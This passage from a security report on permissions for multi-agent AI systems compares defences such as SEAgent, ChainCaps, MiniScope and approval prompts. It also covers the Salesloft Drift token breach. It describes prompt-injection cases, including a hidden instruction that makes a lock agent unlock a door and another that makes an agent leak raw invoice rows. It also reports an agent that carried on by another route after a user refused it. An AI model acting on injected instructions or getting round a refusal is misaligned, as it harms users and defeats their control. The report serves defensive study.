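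Signing should still stop an attacker without the key from forging an approval, moving one to another task or using one twice, though the experiment did not test this. The experiment's result applies to proposals for signed records of delegation, such as the actor chains that Prasad and colleagues want to add to token exchange. Signatures can protect the list of agents that handled a task from tampering, but an agent on that list may have been acting for an attacker when it signed.

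The researchers built the first policy check from the same labels they used to grade the trials, which gave it an advantage. They therefore wrote a second policy without the labels, a list of permitted actions and resources, and it also stopped every unsafe action. But they wrote the tasks too, so this doesn't show that a company could write an equally accurate list for its own agents.

Safin and colleagues also added a model that removes false claims of approval before the Validator reads the material. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator also began to approve unsafe tasks (three of 72 trials, or 4.2%), but the Executor's checks stopped all of them. A company can therefore use a more lenient reviewer if a reliable check comes after it.

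The Executor checked the action itself, without needing to trace the chain back to its origin. This works when somebody can list the permitted actions. But it checks each call separately, so a policy that lets an administrator's agents edit tickets would have allowed the copy in Costello's test.

### SEAgent's record of who told whom

SEAgent, the defence proposed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, does keep the history. It uses mandatory access control, which means the system enforces its rules on every program, regardless of that program's own settings or decisions. For each task, SEAgent builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, adding an arrow whenever one passes information to another. Before a tool runs, it checks whether the arrows leading to that tool match a forbidden path.

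The paper gives the example of a household system with an agent that controls a smart lock. The user installs a web browser agent from an outside developer, who has hidden an instruction in it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. The browser agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent obeys its message. With SEAgent running, the graph contains this path:

```
web browser agent → smart lock agent → UnlockDoor
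```

The owner has labelled the browser agent as unverified and the unlocking tool as highly sensitive. One of SEAgent's rules blocks any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears earlier in the path. So SEAgent blocks the call, and would still block it if the message had passed through five other agents on the way.

Another rule blocks email when a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data appears earlier in the path. This would stop the salary summary if the company labeled its file reader as such a tool. But, as with the Compositor, the label applies to the whole tool, so the rule would also block emails containing the canteen menu.

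On the AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one protected by SEAgent. The researchers also used InjecAgent, another collection of simulated attacks, and added attacks that plant instructions in a database the agent consults. Those succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the kind of harm, and never with SEAgent.

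Both collections test single agents. The paper relies on the smart lock case for attacks that pass from one agent to another, because the researchers found no large benchmark for them. They also ran SEAgent on simulated travel and mortgage tasks with nine and five agents, but they switched off its labels and rules. Those runs measure speed and task success, not how often the rules would interrupt agents that are cooperating properly.

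SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, so it does not block a harmful path that nobody anticipated. Some rules can prompt the user instead of blocking the call, and the user can then allow that path permanently.

The graph can only include agents that SEAgent monitors. If the lock's manufacturer ran the lock agent on its own servers, the graph would end at the manufacturer's service. The owner could label the whole service as sensitive, but SEAgent couldn't distinguish a request that checks the battery from one that opens the door unless the manufacturer offered them as separate tools.

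### Tokens stolen from Salesloft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft provides for its customers' websites. No AI agent chose any of the steps, but the breach is relevant because Drift held credentials for its customers' accounts at other companies, as agents working across companies often do.

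Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud, took the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers, and used them to read their data.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the attacks, dates the thefts from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as an approved application inside Salesforce. Salesloft held the tokens, so anyone who broke into its cloud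 could also enter the customers' Salesforce accounts.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published a timeline of the attack. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. Over the next few days they counted its records, studied how its support team worked and looked up the API's limits. On 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted credentials into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

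### Cancelling access one issuer at a time

A company that controls every system in a chain can disable an agent's account and cancel its tokens in one place. No single identity provider covered all the systems connected to Drift, so several companies had to cancel different credentials.

| Credential | Who could cancel it | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked them on 20 August |
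| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | Google | Revoked them after finding on 28 August that attackers had used some |
| API keys that customers had given Drift | Each customer, at each service | Salesloft urged customers to revoke them |
| Cloudflare API tokens in the support cases | Cloudflare | Replaced all 104 |

The revocation on 20 August came three days after the attackers finished exporting Cloudflare's cases. It also left other connections open. The attackers had used Drift Email's tokens on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, but Google confirmed this only on 28 August. Until then, Salesloft had indicated that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected.

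Salesloft later changed all the client keys it managed centrally, which made the affected OAuth tokens useless. This came closest to cutting off all access at once, but each API key remained valid at the service that had issued it. Short token lifetimes would not have been enough either. The Hacker News reports that the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when old ones expire.

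Customers needed to hear about the theft before they could look for further damage. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about it on 23 August, 11 days after the attackers' first login. Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, received no notice that the breach had affected it, but it investigated anyway and found that Drift Email had exposed one of its email accounts.

Restricting tokens to known internet addresses could have worked before anybody knew about the theft. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic comes from a published set of addresses, so a service that accepted Drift's tokens only from those addresses would have refused the attackers when they connected from elsewhere. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for connections between companies. They would be weaker against attackers who could send requests from inside Drift's own cloud, which these attackers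 had entered.

### What each company's log would contain

To understand the breach, investigators had to combine records from several companies, each covering part of the attack.

| Log | What it would contain | What it would not contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft's records of GitHub and its cloud | The attackers' access to the code and to Drift's systems | The queries they sent directly to Salesforce |
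| Salesforce's log for Cloudflare's account | Logins with Drift's credential, the addresses they came from, and the queries | How the caller had obtained the credential |
| Google's log for a Workspace account | Drift Email's access to the mailbox | Anything done at Salesforce |
| Cloudflare's log of its own API | A failed attempt on 9 August to check one of its tokens | The traffic between Drift and Salesforce |

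The attackers deleted the export job from Cloudflare's Salesforce account less than a minute after it finished. Cloudflare reconstructed the job from other log entries, and Larsen and colleagues confirm that deleting jobs did not remove the logs. Cloudflare warns that companies often have difficulty capturing records of traffic between two outside services. The data belonged to Cloudflare, but Drift and Salesforce were both outside services.

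IP addresses helped connect these records. Google and Salesloft also published the two addresses the attackers used to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, so other customers could search their logs for them. A hijacked agent would probably leave no such clue, because it would call from its usual address with its own credential.

Suppose the director's office agent asks a consultancy's agent to compare the company's pay with the market, and the consultancy's agent saves the figures in a database run by a third company. The office agent's host can log the director's request, the message to the consultancy and the reply. The consultancy's log contains the message and its agent's call to the database. The database's log shows a new record from the consultancy's agent but need not mention the director or her company.

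A shared task identifier, like the one Microsoft wants in every log entry, could link the three logs if all three companies recorded it. The director's company would also need the right to see the other two logs and would have to trust that they were complete. Revoking the office agent's token would not delete the figures from the database, and the director's company has no account there that would let it delete them. The last call it can refuse is the office agent's message to the consultancy, so it has to apply any limit on the salary data before that message goes out.

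## Who writes the rules, and how much useful work they block

The director's company can keep salary data away from the consultancy's agent only if someone has already decided where that data may go. Narrow tokens, written purposes and refund caps also require someone to decide in advance what an agent may do, even though the problem arose because nobody could predict its actions.

A rule can stop a chain of actions without naming it, so a company with 32 tools can write one manifest per tool instead of reviewing 863,040 possible four-step chains. But each manifest governs every chain that includes its tool, so one mistake can affect thousands of chains.

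### Three sets of manifests

Jiang and colleagues measured how much ChainCaps, their proxy that gives each value a budget of permitted destinations, depends on the quality of its manifests. They ran it with expert manifests, manifests written from a checklist, and naive ones.

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Legitimate tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| Checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
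| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests both permitted leaks and blocked useful work. ChainCaps enforces a manifest exactly as written, including its mistakes. An author in a hurry might let the salary file go to any web address, which permits the leak. The same author might also forget to list the personnel folder, which stops the director from saving her own report.

These percentages are consistent with a test of only 11 attacks, so the results for the expert and checklist manifests may differ by a single attack. The gap between the checklist and naive manifests is much too wide to be explained that way. It suggests that a short list of things to check recovers most of the protection, which is good news for companies without specialists.

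Jiang and colleagues call writing manifests the main obstacle to using ChainCaps, since the proxy adds only 0.13 milliseconds to a typical call. For tools without manifests, they tried searching the tools' names and descriptions for words that suggest an outside effect. The search found every sink in their collection but also flagged many harmless tools, so they recommend it only as a starting point.

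Even good manifests leave some false alarms. Completion rates were 96% to 100% on the ordinary tasks in the main test, but the false-alarm rate was 45% on a harder set of legitimate tasks. It fell to 20% when ChainCaps reset the context budget between tasks. A reset can't help when a single task needs both sensitive and public material, so a company whose agents often mix the two should expect results closer to those on the harder set.

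### Which tools the Compositor lets an agent combine

Okta charted a trade-off between usefulness and exposure in a simulation but didn't explain how it measured either. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* gives exact counts for the Compositor, which merges the policies of all the tools in a session. In the strict mode, every tool in a session must have the same classification. The looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps anything classified above Public away from tools that send data outside.

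| | Possible combinations | Blocked in strict mode | Blocked in looser mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Three policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

An agent that needs three tools with three different policies can therefore start work in only 25 of 560 possible combinations in strict mode. Twenty of those combine Confidential policies, four combine Internal ones and one combines the three Public ones. The looser mode allows 221 combinations. In 220 of them every tool works only inside the company, and in the other one every tool handles only public data. The email policy is incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent that can send email cannot use tools under any other policy in the same session.

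These are shares of possible combinations, not of real tasks. Many of the 560 would never occur in practice, and tools that people use together often share a policy. The catalogue's tools for finding, searching and reading files all share one, so the Compositor never blocks a session that uses only those tools. If we count triples of tools instead of policies, the strict mode blocks 90.7% and the looser mode 47.4%.

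Strict mode can still block a common task. A coding agent can't read a program and run its tests in one session, because the catalogue classes the file reader as Confidential and the shell, which runs commands, as Restricted. The looser mode allows this because neither tool sends anything outside. According to the paper, the rates depend on how a catalogue spreads its policies across the four levels, so a company can learn its own rates only by running its usual tasks through the Compositor.

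The paper defends strict policies because wrongly blocked work is easier to put right than a data leak. Someone whose task fails will complain, and the Compositor's rejection identifies the policy responsible, so its owner can correct it. Nobody can take back leaked data. This is a good argument for strict rules on salary files, but it holds only if people wait for the correction. They may switch to an agent with no such checks, and the company then loses the protection along with the useful work.

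The paper also suggests splitting a long job into shorter sessions, which recovers some usefulness but adds another rule that someone has to get right. One session could read the spreadsheet and save a summary, and another could email the summary. The second session is safe only if it starts with the summary's classification. The Compositor accepts a starting classification but assumes Public if nobody supplies one, so forgetting to set it could let the salary email go out.

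### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, try to avoid writing new rules by using the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Their system lists the API methods each scope permits, then places one scope above another in a hierarchy if it permits all the same methods and more. It compares methods rather than scope names, because the names can be misleading. For example, Outlook's "Mail.ReadWrite" scope sounds as if it includes everything in "Mail.Read", but it doesn't.

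MiniScope then handles a request in four steps:

1. The agent submits its plan as a list of API calls.
2. A solver finds the set of scopes that covers every call at the lowest cost, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it permits.
3. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them with the choices familiar from a phone: always allow, allow once, allow for this session, or don't allow.
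4. MiniScope checks each call against the grants and attaches the real credential itself, so the model never holds it.

The solver is necessary because choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs two calls. Scope A permits the first and four other methods, scope B permits the second and five others, and scope C permits both and five others. Choosing separately gives A and B, which permit a total of 11 methods, while C alone permits 7. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can each be authorized by more than one scope.

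Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. Commercial models matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and open-weights models 20% to 34%. When the commercial models were wrong, they mostly requested too much access. The test favours MiniScope because it treats the solver's answer as correct by definition. The solver also weights all methods equally by default, so a scope that permits one kind of deletion scores better than one that permits ten kinds of reading. Developers can change the weights, but someone then has to judge how dangerous each method is.

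The method did find excessive permissions. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only features for reading email, but it requested scopes that permitted 50 methods, including some that changed or deleted email. The solver found a set of scopes that permitted 32.

To estimate the effort for users, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of them, depending on the simulated user's habits. When a language model played the user, it confirmed about a quarter as often as it did when asked about each method separately. MiniScope slowed the agent by 1% to 6%, not counting the time people take to answer. No real people took part, so the simulation doesn't measure how well users would answer.

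MiniScope wouldn't stop the salary email, because the director would grant both scopes the task needs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prevent misuse within a granted scope. It can do more against a hidden instruction. In their example, a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email tells the agent to delete it afterwards. MiniScope then asks for permission to send and delete messages, and the attack fails only if the user notices that the request includes deletion.

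### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that reviews each call in the person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

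Anthropic published these figures while making the classifier the default, so it had a reason to emphasise them. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, whereas a developer looking after a live database would probably take more care. But the stakes were the same throughout each session, so they don't easily explain the decline. The same decline could affect any design that often asks for permission, including MiniScope at the upper end of its range.

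Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But commands often don't show what will happen, as plans do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code is in that file. Of the 290 reports of trouble with agents and files in that paper, 105 involved user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, prompts gave them too little information.

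*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, rather than trust. Refusing can be frustrating too. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, leaving the interviewee unsure whether it still respected the limit. The interviewee meant to set a rule for the whole task, but each refusal covered only one call.

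Better approval prompts help, but they have a drawback. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how people approve chains of actions much like the salary email. In their example, a user wants an outside auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the approved auditor. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules.

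| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool and arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

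Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval that includes zero. Even with the summary, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a study where half the requests were unsafe. Reviewers who see an unsafe request once a month would probably do worse. At 33 seconds per prompt, a developer who reviewed 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them.

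The software that writes the summary can also miss things. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions without a person involved, the share of unsafe effects carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### When users write their own rules

People could make fewer decisions by setting rules once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what its user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another had a model approve some and refer the rest to them. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

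People who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved everything individually and 53.9% for those with the model's help. The difference from the model-assisted group was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions the assistant carried out for them. Writing the rules and answering the remaining prompts took about as long as approving everything individually.

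The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group alone, so not everyone was assigned to a group at random. People may also welcome some actions outside the task. All 31 rule-writers who received a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it. Letting the assistant read private messages is harder to excuse, and 17 of 23 rule-writers allowed it, compared with only 12 of the 34 people who reviewed each action individually.

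Experienced users also write loose rules. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the safer alternative, an isolated environment called a sandbox, as "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

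The classifier spares users much of this work, but Anthropic then decides what counts as dangerous. Customers can add their own prohibitions. The study tested commands that were dangerous by themselves, so its 89% figure is weak evidence about a harmless-looking email at the end of a chain. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

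### The judgement in a purpose

Purpose checks need more human judgement than a list of permitted tools. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that, for realistic work, choosing D (the context that may influence a message) and α (the features of the message that matter) can take substantial judgement. Their proof about monitors of single runs holds for any D and α, but these choices determine what counts as a violation.

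If D for the scheduling assistant includes the type of each event as well as free and busy times, the assistant may help more, but a confidential interview is then allowed to affect what it offers. If α records which slots the assistant offers but not their length, the assistant could offer short meetings whenever an interview is in the calendar, and an auditor using α would find nothing wrong.

The choices for the director's summary include whether it may reflect average pay, the gap between departments or the number of people who left after a pay review, and whether rounding a figure makes it acceptable. The security team can't settle these questions alone, because the answers depend on what the company is willing to tell the people on the list.

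### Who does the work

Each answer to compositional failure gives the work to different people.

| Answer | Who writes the rules | What they need to know | A likely mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity and narrow grants | API owners define scopes, security teams assign them, and users approve additions | Which operations a job needs | Granting a broad scope because a narrow one stopped the work |
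| Limits on data | Tool authors describe their tools, and security teams decide where data may go | Everything a tool does with its input | Omitting a destination, or allowing all of them |
| Purpose checks | The team that runs the agent, with its users | What the job may reveal and to whom | Writing a purpose too vague to test |
| Safer APIs | API owners | Which operations are dangerous whoever calls them | Exempting tokens from a safeguard that covers people |

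*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* notes that developers understand their own tools but want permissive policies so that the tools run smoothly. It therefore has developers write the policies, while a central security team sets the classification scheme and the minimum level for each kind of data. Disputes remain because a developer whose chain failed wants a rule relaxed, and only the rule's owner can relax it. Tools also change, so the policies need regular review.

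An API owner's rules protect the most people, because one delay on deletions covers every customer, whichever agent makes the call. But Railway can't know which mailing lists may receive a customer's salary figures. The personnel department does know, and can decide once, when it creates the spreadsheet, where the contents may go. The director then only has to approve exceptions, and the prompt can show her that the message draws on the salary file and that the list includes outside consultants. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that people will still approve some messages they shouldn't. For data that nobody can recall once it's sent, the department may prefer a rule that she can't override.
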